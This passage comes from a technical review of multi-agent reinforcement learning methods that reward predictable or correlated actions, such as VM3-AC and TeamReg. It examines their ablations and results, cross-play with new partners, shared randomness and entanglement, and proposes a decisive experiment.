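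The theory predicts this pattern, but the comparison does not isolate the predictability term. VM3-AC has an entropy bonus, while Kim and colleagues built their versions of MAVEN and social influence on MA-AC, which has none. In their 2020 preprint, they found that an entropy bonus alone improved on MA-AC, so some of VM3-AC's lead over the other two uses of mutual information should be credited to entropy. They also chose β separately for each task, between 0.05 and 0.2, and list no corresponding weights for the rival bonuses.

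VM3-AC was also tested on three StarCraft maps with a modified reward. The team lost 0.1 per step, gained 10 for each enemy killed, lost 1 for each ally killed, and gained 200 for winning. It earned nothing for wounding an enemy. VM3-AC beat FOP, MAVEN and three other methods, and its lead was clearest on a map where three units face three tough enemies that each take a long time to kill. The comparison with FOP is the most informative because this version of VM3-AC extends FOP. The new reward makes the task harder to learn, but the results can't be compared with published scores on the standard benchmark.

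### What the ablations isolate

The most direct test of the independent-entropy view compares VM3-AC with MA-SAC, the soft actor-critic that keeps only the task reward and the entropy bonus. In the 2020 preprint, VM3-AC outperformed MA-SAC in two versions of multi-walker, three of predator-prey and one of cooperative navigation. Kim and colleagues attribute the gap to the predictability term, but MA-SAC also lacks the shared signal, which could explain some of the difference.

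The 2023 paper adds a third learner for multi-walker, VM3-AC trained without the shared signal. It did better than MA-SAC and worse than the full method. Together, the three learners fill three of four possible combinations:

| | No predictability term | Predictability term |
|---|---|---|
| **No shared signal** | MA-SAC | VM3-AC without the signal |
| **Shared signal** | Not tested | VM3-AC |

The most important missing comparison is with agents that have a shared signal and an entropy bonus but no reward for predictability. These agents can already correlate their actions, so only this comparison would show what the reward adds. Chen and colleagues ran this kind of comparison for SIC's bonus in predator-prey, and the bonus raised scores by at most 7%.

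The left-hand and right-hand learners in the top row differ in a less obvious way. Without a shared signal, there is no dependence to reward, and with an accurate predictor agent i's total bonus comes to

(β/N) H(aᵢ|s) − (β/N) Σⱼ H(aⱼ|s),

where the sum runs over its teammates. The first term is the agent's own entropy at the reduced weight of β/N, which is 0.025 in a team of four with β = 0.1. The second term lowers the value of states in which teammates act at random. In the implementation, this reduction affects the value estimates but not the direct update of the policy.

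Kim and colleagues credit VM3-AC's gain over MA-SAC to "passive modeling" of teammates, but MA-SAC might have performed as well with a smaller entropy weight. They list β for VM3-AC on each task but give no separate values for MA-SAC.

The signal helped VM3-AC in multi-walker, but comparing the method with and without it does not show why. The signal links the agents, but it also feeds eight or more random numbers into each policy, adding noise that the implemented entropy bonus does not count. Giving each agent its own private signal would keep the extra noise and the network inputs the same while removing the link between agents.

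Kim and colleagues also varied β in multi-walker, trying 0, 0.05, 0.1 and 0.15, and found that values between 0.05 and 0.1 worked well. Because β multiplies both the entropy and the predictability terms, setting it to zero removes both, and the sweep can't separate their effects.

The most direct evidence of correlated exploration comes from the hunt with four predators, who all start in the centre of the map. Kim and colleagues plotted the predators' positions five steps into an episode, early in training, for several seeds. VM3-AC's agents had set off in pairs, while MA-SAC's tended to scatter individually. This is encouraging because the task requires pairs. But the plots are only a few snapshots, with no count of how often pairs formed. Each predator also observes the others' positions, so two predators can stay together by following one another even if their choices at each step are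 independent given those positions. The plots therefore support coordinated search but don't establish that the agents' simultaneous actions depended on one another.

### Later comparisons

Three large comparisons from 2026 include related methods as baselines, but not VM3-AC or TeamReg. *MAGIC* includes social influence on three particle tasks but not on StarCraft, where it uses PMIC. PMIC rewards the link between the state and the joint action, so its losing to MAPPO on a SMACv2 battle is little evidence about rewarding predictable actions.

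Oh and colleagues tested two related methods with ten seeds per task. MAVEN uses a shared signal, and COIN rewards agents for exploration that influences others. The table gives average returns, with standard deviations in brackets. The plain learner is MAPPO on the first four tasks and IPPO on the three robot tasks.

| Task | Plain learner | MAVEN | COIN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight agents crossing a narrow gap | −1477 (288) | −1584 (432) | −2729 (388) |
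| Six predators, two prey | 3622 (565) | 2329 (374) | 216 (663) |
| Battle, 8 vs 9 | 0.542 (0.009) | 0.450 (0.094) | 0.193 (0.017) |
| Battle, 27 vs 30 | 0.430 (0.015) | 0.238 (0.039) | 0.120 (0.034) |
| Four-part walking robot | 1659 (41) | 2282 (270) | 2724 (427) |
| The same robot carrying a ball | 830 (158) | 1498 (128) | 1702 (173) |
| Six-part running robot | 2720 (114) | 2398 (103) | 1678 (476) |

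Both methods did worse than the plain learner on three of the first four tasks, though MAVEN's difference on the narrow gap is within the noise. Both did much better on the walking robot, with or without the ball, where each agent controls one part of the same body. These results suggest that linking agents helps most when their actions have immediate physical effects on one another, which also fits VM3-AC's large lead in multi-walker. However, both methods did worse on the running robot.

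Tuning may account for part of the results in the table. Oh and colleagues chose each baseline's settings from two or three candidates, using a single seed, while Roy and colleagues tried 50 with three seeds each. Results can depend heavily on the bonus weight. In *Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Epigraph-Form Guided Exploration*, Son, Jung and colleagues (2026) found that a novelty bonus led to effective exploration on the narrow-gap task with a weight of 0.1, but did worse with 0.02 and 1.

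Son and colleagues also compared their method, over five seeds, with COIN, HASAC and DiCO, which enforces diversity among agents. They conclude that all three kinds of signal can dominate learning and make coordination collapse. HASAC uses only an entropy bonus, so their conclusion also applies to independent randomness. The two studies come from the same university and share two authors, and each reports results that favour its own method, so neither independently confirms the other.

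VM3-AC's gain on a fixed map with sparse rewards may not carry over to newer benchmarks. In *Self-Supervised Goal-Reaching Results in Multi-Agent Cooperation and Exploration* (2025), IPPO won no games on three maps of the original StarCraft benchmark with sparse rewards, but it won some on SMACv2, which most researchers consider harder. The suggested explanation is that the randomness built into SMACv2 makes agents explore more widely. If so, an exploration bonus would help less there. *Credit Assignment and Efficient Exploration based on Influence Scope* (2025) still uses the original benchmark for its sparse-reward tests, following earlier work. Neither Roy and colleagues nor Kim and colleagues tested their methods on SMACv2.

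### How good is the evidence?

TeamReg and VM3-AC have been tested mostly by their own designers. The main independent check on VM3-AC is Li and colleagues' comparison, in which it learned to hunt with 24 predators while the entropy-only learner failed. This result supports the combination of the predictability term and the shared signal. Jaques and colleagues' ablation of social influence is cleaner than any of VM3-AC's ablations because it kept the predictive network and removed only the reward, but it tested delayed influence in games where agents have individual rewards.

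The number of seeds is also too small to detect these effects reliably. If TeamReg's true advantage over teammate modelling and the variation between seeds both match what Roy and colleagues measured, an 80% chance of detecting the advantage at the 5% level would require about 18 seeds per method on Spread and 77 on Bounce, but they used ten. The same calculation isn't possible for VM3-AC, because Kim and colleagues present the benchmark results as learning curves, without a table of final scores and their variability.

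Few of these studies measure the dependence that the bonus is meant to create. Roy and colleagues report prediction error on one task and the agreement between masks on all four. Kim and colleagues show the agents' positions but not the mutual information between their actions. This omission is more serious because of the shortcut in VM3-AC's entropy bonus.

Looking back on TeamReg, Roy says such extra objectives help when "properly designed and well calibrated" and hurt when they correlate too weakly with the main goal. The search results support the point about calibration, since the best λ₂ was more than a hundred times larger on Spread than on Bounce and Chase. A designer who doesn't know the right weight in advance has to spend compute searching for it.

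### An experiment that could settle the question

A decisive experiment would start from one learner and add a single ingredient at a time:

| Version | What the change from the row above tests |
|---|---|
| Entropy bonus only | (starting point) |
| Add a private random signal for each agent | Extra noise and extra network inputs |
| Replace the private signals with one shared signal | Shared randomness |
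| Add a predictor that shares layers with the policy but earns no reward | Network capacity and teammate modelling |
| Reward agents for actions that the predictor gets right | The predictability term |

Each version would need its own search for the entropy weight, with the same budget, because the predictability term also reduces the reward for private randomness. The versions with a signal should estimate each agent's entropy by averaging over many draws of z, so that the bonus matches the derivation. The tasks should include some where agents must change their actions together, such as the climbing game, and some where separate exploration may be enough, such as Spread. Twenty seeds would be a reasonable minimum.

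The experiment should also measure the mutual information between agents' actions. Researchers can estimate it by holding a state fixed and drawing thousands of joint actions from the trained policies, with a new z each time. This takes little compute in a simulator and requires no further environment steps. If the final change in the table raised both the mutual information and the return, the predictability term would be working as intended. If it raised the return while the mutual information stayed near zero, the gain would have to come from something else, such as a smaller effective entropy bonus. If it raised the mutual information but not the return, the agents would be learning to depend on one another in ways that don't help the team.

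## Does the dependence survive after training?

The comparisons so far measure agents under their training conditions. After training, agents may lose access to the shared signal, work with partners from another training run, or face opponents who adapt to them.

### Why a cooperative team can do without shared randomness

In principle, a team with a shared reward loses nothing by giving up a random signal. Suppose we list, before an episode begins, every random number the agents will use, including the shared signal z at each step and each agent's private noise. With the list fixed, each agent's action depends only on its observations, so the joint policy is deterministic. The team's expected return is the average over all possible lists, so at least one list does at least as well as the average. The agents can memorise that list and use it in every episode.

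Gardiner, Romero and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Coordinate via Quantum Entanglement in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, describe the same fact geometrically. In a finite problem, the policies available to agents with shared randomness are exactly the mixtures of independent policies. These policies form a many-sided solid whose corners are deterministic policies. In a one-round game, the expected return changes linearly across the solid, so at least one corner is optimal.

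A shared signal can speed up the search for a good joint policy, as in the climbing game, but it cannot raise the return of the best joint policy.

The argument assumes that the agents have enough memory to follow the list. Suppose two agents observe and remember nothing, and their task gives 1 point first for (left, left), then for (right, right), and so on in alternation, switching only after the agents meet the current requirement. Agents that always do the same thing earn at most one point. Agents that flip separate fair coins earn a point on a quarter of the steps, and no other independent probabilities do better. With one shared coin, they earn a point on half the steps. If each agent could remember its own last action, the pair could alternate and earn a point on every step, so the shared coin is a partial substitute for memory. Gardiner and colleagues note more generally that shared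 randomness can make finite-state controllers (policies with a fixed number of internal memory states) more efficient.

### Running VM3-AC without communication

VM3-AC draws a new z at every step and gives it to all the agents, which is easy in a simulator but would require communication after training. Kim and colleagues propose two ways to avoid that communication.

The first is to give every agent the same random number generator, seed and starting time before deployment, so that they produce identical values of z without communicating. Their clocks must stay aligned, which Kim and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation. If one agent restarts one step late, it reads the wrong entry in the sequence from then on. Its z is then independent of its teammates', so the agents keep the extra noise but lose the link between their actions.

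The second approach replaces z with its mean, which is zero. The agents then choose independently given their observations. Kim and colleagues compared the two approaches in predator-prey, averaging over seven seeds and 20 episodes. They switched off the agents' private noise in both cases, so only z differed.

| Number of predators | Return with random z | Return with z at its mean |
|---|---|---|
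| 2 | 413 | 409 |
| 3 | 734 | 743 |
| 4 | 1123 | 1147 |

The differences range from a loss of 1% to a gain of 2%, and Kim and colleagues do not report the spread between seeds. They conclude that the policies can run fully decentralised without noticeable loss. Their explanation is that training with z stores the coordination in the weights of the policy networks, so it remains when z stops varying.

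Another possible explanation is that the policies had learned to ignore z, in which case replacing it would change nothing. This is plausible because the shortcut in VM3-AC's entropy bonus gives agents that rely on z a lower bonus than agents that do not. Measuring how much each agent's action changes as z varies would distinguish the two explanations. The comparison also leaves out multi-walker, the other of the two tasks where VM3-AC led by the most.

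The mean can also be a poor choice of z. Suppose two agents carry a long pole towards a pillar and must both pass on its left or both on its right. If they have learned to go left when z is positive and right when it is negative, turning more sharply the further z is from zero, then z = 0 sends them straight into the pillar. By the argument from the memorised list, some fixed sequence of signals does at least as well as random ones, but that sequence need not be all zeros. A designer could try several sequences in the simulator and deploy the best.

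Kim and colleagues recognise part of this problem. In their example of two agents who have to meet, the agents still met when z stayed at its mean. They point out that this depended on the range of z, which always pushed each agent the same way, but that a neural network can learn to shift z by a constant, which makes the exact range less important. A constant shift would not help the agents with the pole, because it would move the point at which they switch sides without indicating which side to choose.

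Li and colleagues argue that a method that needs a shared signal after training violates decentralised execution and fails where agents cannot communicate globally. They criticise both MAVEN and SIC on these grounds, but the objection applies more strongly to MAVEN. SIC draws its shared signal z from a fixed distribution, so its agents can load the values in advance. MAVEN computes z from the initial state, which each agent usually sees only in part, so the agents need a message at the start of every episode.

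### Signals that carry information

Lee, Sathish and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue by contrast that some teams should keep a channel open after training. Woojun Kim, who led the work on VM3-AC, is a co-author. Their argument concerns teams that a single operator already monitors, such as warehouse robots, traffic networks and cloud computing services. If conditions change in a way that no agent can see, decentralised agents cannot realign, and more training cannot fix this. Lee and colleagues call this the *recoverability gap*.

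One proposal is *centralised training with mixed execution*. A coordinator that sees the whole team's state sends each agent a high-level signal, such as a role or a subgoal, every k steps. In between, each agent acts on its own observations and the latest signal. If k is infinite, the coordinator assigns roles only once. Without any signal, this is ordinary decentralised execution.

Lee and colleagues illustrate the gap with a game in which N identical agents each choose one of N lanes. An agent alone in its lane adds 1 to the team reward, and each agent in a shared lane subtracts c. Agents that cannot tell themselves apart must all use the same policy, and the only shared equilibrium policy is to choose lanes uniformly at random. With four agents, each one collides with probability 0.58, and with c = 1 the team averages −0.6 out of a possible 4. As the team grows, each agent's probability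 of colliding rises towards 0.63.

A coordinator that assigns the lanes removes the collisions. A common signal like VM3-AC's would not, because identical agents that receive the same z have the same action probabilities. Lee and colleagues concede that fixed labels solve this version of the game, since each agent can always take the lane that matches its number.

They therefore add a second version in which fixed roles stop working. Four agents play for 200 steps, and a hidden assignment of agents to lanes changes every 25 steps. The coordinator sees the assignment and passes it on every k steps. If k is at most 25, the agents learn of every change and recover within about k steps. With a larger k, they spend some periods following an assignment that no longer applies. If the coordinator fails, the agents keep following their last signal, and in one configuration their total fell from 670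 to 432. Teams that consulted the coordinator less often lost proportionally less when it failed.

The coordinator is guaranteed an advantage in this game because only the coordinator sees the variable that determines the reward. The game helps clarify how often a team needs updating, but it does not provide an estimate of how much a real warehouse would gain. It also supports a different kind of signal from the one in VM3-AC or SIC, where agents share random numbers that contain no information about the task. Agents cannot learn from a seed loaded before deployment that their assignment has changed.

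### Entanglement as a shared resource

Quantum entanglement is an exception to the argument from the memorised list. When two agents each hold one of a pair of entangled particles, each can choose a measurement based on its own observation and act on the outcome. John Bell proved in 1964 that the outcomes can depend on one another in ways that no list agreed in advance can reproduce. The agents cannot use the particles to communicate, because neither learns anything about the other's observation.

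The standard example is the CHSH game. A referee gives each of two players a random bit, and each player answers with a bit. They win if their answers match, unless both received a 1, in which case their answers must differ. If both players always answer 0, they win 75% of the time, and sharing random numbers cannot improve on that. Players who share entangled particles can win about 85% of the time.

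Gardiner and colleagues trained agents to find such strategies from experience. They represented the choice of measurement in a form that gradient-based learning can adjust. A learned coordinator produced the correlated outcomes, and each agent's policy received that agent's outcome as an extra input. In CHSH and three other one-round games, every run with an entropy bonus beat the best strategy possible without entanglement. In CHSH, three of the runs without the bonus only matched that strategy. Gardiner and colleagues had expected this, because some of the best strategies without entanglement are deterministic, and the entropy bonus makes it harder for agents to settle on one.

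Another experiment used a multi-step task in which two routers send customers to servers, and each router sees only how long its own customer will take. The routers have to keep waiting times short while leaving servers idle long enough to do useful background work. At most levels of background work, the learned entangled policies produced shorter waits than the best known policies with shared randomness.

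These experiments are simulations that assume the particles arrive in perfect condition and allow entanglement to link only actions at the same time step. Gardiner and colleagues leave realistic hardware constraints to future work and name high-frequency trading, where messages between exchanges arrive too late to be useful, as a possible application.

### New partners and arbitrary conventions

A pair of agents can become predictable to one another by adopting a convention that nobody else uses. Forkel, Ruhdorfer and colleagues (2025), in *High Entropy Regularization Leads to Symmetry-Equivariant Policies in Dec-POMDPs*, illustrate this with the following game:

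| | Second agent plays A | Second agent plays B | Second agent plays C |
|---|---|---|---|
| First agent plays A | 2 | −2 | 1 |
| First agent plays B | −2 | 2 | 1 |
| First agent plays C | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Training in self-play, where agents play only with the partners they are learning with, leads to (A,A) or (B,B), which both earn 2. Nothing in the game favours one over the other, so separate runs settle on different ones. In cross-play, which pairs agents from separate runs, an agent that plays A earns −2 with a partner that plays B. If half the runs settle on each convention, the average return in cross-play is 0. Agents that always play C would earn 1 with any partner that does the same.

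A bonus for predictable actions does not help separate runs choose the same convention, because swapping the names of the actions leaves mutual information unchanged. With a shared signal, the agents also need a convention for what each value of z means. Suppose one run learns to play (A,A) when z is positive and (B,B) when it is negative, and another run learns the reverse. Each pair earns 2 every round and reaches the full bit of mutual information. If an agent from one run plays with an agent from the other and both receive the same z, their actions mismatch every time and they earn −2.

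Li and colleagues raise the related worry that maximising mutual information makes it easier for an agent to overfit its strategy to its teammates' behaviour. Roy and colleagues suggest, by contrast, that agents trained without regard to their teammates' behaviour could not adapt to a new teammate, and that training agents to predict one another should make them more aware of their partners. TeamReg, however, trains each agent to predict particular teammates and to act as those teammates expect, and it discards the predictions after training.

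### What high entropy does for cross-play

Forkel and colleagues prove that a strong enough entropy bonus removes the problem of conventions. They show that every finite cooperative game has a threshold for the entropy coefficient α above which training leads to the same joint policy from any starting point. That policy treats options alike if they can be exchanged by a *symmetry*, which is a way of renaming the states, observations and actions that leaves the game unchanged, such as swapping A and B in the game above. Agents from separate runs then earn as much together as they do with their own partners.

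At the end of such training, each agent's policy has the form

πᵢ(a|h) ∝ exp( Qᵢ(h,a)/α ),

where h is the agent's history of observations and actions, and Qᵢ is the task reward that the agent can expect after action a. With a large α, the probabilities are nearly equal and hardly respond to small differences in Q. One run's early preference for A therefore fades instead of reinforcing itself. In the example, Forkel and colleagues found the threshold between 1.0 and 1.2. At 1.2, the formula gives A and B a probability of about 28% each and C about 44%, and the pair earns 0.69 on average. If the agents then always take their most probable action, which Forkel and colleagues call *greedifying* the policy, they play C and earn 1.

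The proof assumes that the policy stores a separate number for every action after every history, and that training follows the exact gradient in infinitely small steps. An earlier version of the paper also covered noisy updates of ordinary size. Forkel and colleagues withdrew that part after finding an error in its proof, although they still believe the result holds.

The experiments used IPPO in Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own and give one another limited hints. A perfect score is 25. The table gives average scores for greedified policies in self-play and cross-play. The higher coefficient was 0.05 with two to four players and 0.08 with five.

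| Players | Self-play, α = 0.01 | Cross-play, α = 0.01 | Self-play, higher α | Cross-play, higher α |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 24.51 | 15.45 | 24.48 | 24.45 |
| 3 | 24.76 | 3.57 | 24.48 | 24.28 |
| 4 | 24.59 | 0.31 | 24.34 | 24.10 |
| 5 | 24.09 | 0.32 | 23.32 | 21.27 |

With the low coefficient, agents scored about 24 with the partners they trained with, but teams of four or five agents trained separately scored almost nothing. The higher coefficient nearly closed the gap and only slightly lowered self-play scores. In two-player Hanabi, it beat the best earlier cross-play score, 24.30, set by a method designed for cross-play. These averages come from four or five seeds, but the gaps at the low coefficient are far too large to be due to chance.

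In several layouts of the cooking game Overcooked, cross-play scores kept improving as α rose to 0.5, while earlier work had used at most 0.1. In Yokai, a cooperative game in which players track hidden cards, self-play and cross-play scores matched only when α was so high that the agents no longer learned to play well.

Forkel and colleagues also give examples where the method fails. In one, Alice sees a cat or a dog and Bob has to guess which. The pair gets 10 for a right guess and −10 for a wrong one. Alice can switch a light on or off without penalty, show Bob the pet at a penalty, or give up for a reward of 1. Using the light requires an arbitrary convention, so the best policy for strangers is to show the pet. When the penalty for showing it is 3, agents trained with an α between 8.1 and 8.5 learn to do so. When the penalty is 8, Alice gives up instead.

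This happens because, by the formula, Bob's policy at α = 8 is still so random that he names the pet correctly only about 71% of the time, even after seeing it. Showing him the pet is then worth about 6.8 before the penalty for showing it. A penalty of 3 leaves about 3.8, more than the 1 Alice gets for giving up, but a penalty of 8 leaves a loss. If Bob always named the pet correctly, showing it would earn 2 even with the penalty of 8. In the climbing game, a partner's randomness also makes the best action look worse than a safe one.

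In another example, the agents earn 3 if both play A, 3 if both play B, 2 if both play C, and nothing otherwise. High entropy makes A and B equally likely and C less likely. Once the policies are made greedy, each agent picks A or B at random, and the pair earns 1.5 on average instead of the 2 it would get from C. The agents treat A and B alike, consistent with the theorem, but do not learn to avoid choosing between them by playing C.

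The theorem also does not cover every entropy bonus. PPO's bonus rewards randomness in the current decision. The maximum-entropy objective behind soft actor-critic also rewards expected future entropy, which can favour a convention. Forkel and colleagues modify the first game so that a payoff of 2 leads to an extra round with ten actions, all with a payoff of 0. The entropy available in that round increases the bonus for matching on A or on B, so raising α strengthens the incentive to pick one of the two.

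HASAC and VM3-AC both count future entropy, so the theorem does not apply to either. VM3-AC also has the predictability term. As the weight on a plain entropy bonus grows, choosing uniformly at random becomes the single best policy. When the agents have three actions and a shared signal, and exact mutual information has a large weight, all six one-to-one rules for pairing their actions earn the same maximum bonus, so separate runs can settle on different rules however large the weight is.

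Cross-play experiments with a predictability bonus would test this reasoning. Forkel and colleagues did not include such a bonus, and both Kim and colleagues and Roy and colleagues evaluated their agents with the partners they had trained with. The test would take little compute, because Roy and colleagues trained ten seeds of each method on Bounce, a two-agent task. Pairing agents from different seeds would give 90 new pairs per method without further training.

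### Partners with divided interests

In Compromise, the fourth of Roy and colleagues' continuous-control tasks, the two agents receive separate rewards. A spring joins the agents, and each earns 10 when it reaches its own landmark, which then moves. The agents do best by visiting the two landmarks in turn. The table gives average returns over ten seeds, with standard errors in brackets.

| Method | Return |
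|---|---|
| MADDPG | 18.1 (1.1) |
| Teammate modelling | 12.9 (0.9) |
| TeamReg | 8.8 (0.9) |
| Unsynchronised masks | 18.4 (1.3) |
| CoachReg | 31.1 (1.1) |

TeamReg earned less than half as much reward as MADDPG, a gap of more than six standard errors. Learning to predict the other agent accounts for about half of the gap. The rest comes from λ₂, the weight on the term that rewards an agent for being predictable.

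Roy and colleagues examined the failure across the 150 training runs of their hyperparameter search. TeamReg was the only method to produce large differences between the two agents' returns, and it did so only when λ₂ was high. In these cases, one agent stopped going to its own landmark, and the other dragged it along and collected reward alone. This lasted until the passive agent reached its own landmark by accident, learned that this earned reward, and began to pull in its own direction. The dominant agent had never learned to compromise, so the average return fell.

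The timing may explain why the search chose such a poor setting, with λ₂ at 0.56. The search used runs half as long as the final ones and scored each run by its best point, which could occur while one agent was still dominant.

Coordination itself does no harm in this task, since CoachReg's agents earned far more than MADDPG's. Roy and colleagues conclude that rewarding predictability can do harm in competitive tasks, where it would make an agent predictable to its opponent.

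Jaques and colleagues consider influence through messages safer than physical influence, because a listener that learns only from the environment's reward can ignore messages that do not help it. They add that this protection depends on repeated interaction, because a speaker that sends misleading messages loses its influence only gradually.

The protection also disappears when learning stops. A trained listener with fixed weights keeps responding to the messages it learned to rely on, whoever sends them. Roy and colleagues warn of this about coordination in general. An attacker who takes over one agent, or adds a fake teammate, could use the learned dependence to steer the others.

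### A coin that the opponent cannot see

When a team faces an opponent who adapts, shared randomness can be worth keeping permanently. Suppose two teammates and an opponent each choose heads or tails at the same time. The team wins if the teammates match each other and differ from the opponent. The opponent knows the teammates' strategy but can't predict the result of any coin they flip.

If the teammates choose heads independently with probabilities p and q, they win with probability pq when the opponent plays tails and (1−p)(1−q) when the opponent plays heads. The product of these two probabilities is p(1−p) × q(1−q), which is at most 1/16, so the smaller one is at most 1/4. The opponent can therefore always keep their chance of winning at 1/4 or below. If the teammates share a fair coin that the opponent cannot see, they always match, and the opponent guesses their choice half the time,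 so they win with probability 1/2. They cannot guarantee more, because no strategy wins more than half the time against an opponent who flips a fair coin.

| How the teammates choose | Mutual information in bits | Chance of winning against the best reply |
|---|---|---|
| Both always play heads | 0 | 0 |
| Separate fair coins | 0 | 0.25 |
| Hidden fair coins that match nine times in ten | 0.53 | 0.45 |
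| One hidden shared coin | 1 | 0.5 |
| One shared coin that the opponent also sees | 1 | 0 |

The argument from the memorised list fails here because the opponent can learn the list. Chen and colleagues' rock-paper-scissors teams face the same problem, since any fixed move loses to an opponent who expects it. Teammates can instead privately draw one joint plan from an agreed distribution before play. The opponent knows the distribution but not the draw. Game theorists call the best strategy of this kind a *team-maxmin equilibrium with a correlation device*.

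In this game, a reward for mutual information pushes the team towards its best strategy, provided that the task reward rules out always mismatching. But the last two rows of the table earn the same bonus, because it measures only how well the teammates' actions predict one another, not what the opponent can predict. To reward secrecy as well, a designer could subtract the mutual information between the team's actions and what the opponent observes.

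The two ways of running VM3-AC without communication also differ here. Replacing z with its mean barely reduced performance in predator-prey, but in this game it would remove the shared randomness. The team's chance of winning would fall to at most 1/4, and to zero if the remaining policies were deterministic. A common seed would keep the chance at 1/2, provided that the teammates use a new seed for each match. If they reuse one, an opponent who has recorded a single match knows the whole sequence of random draws.
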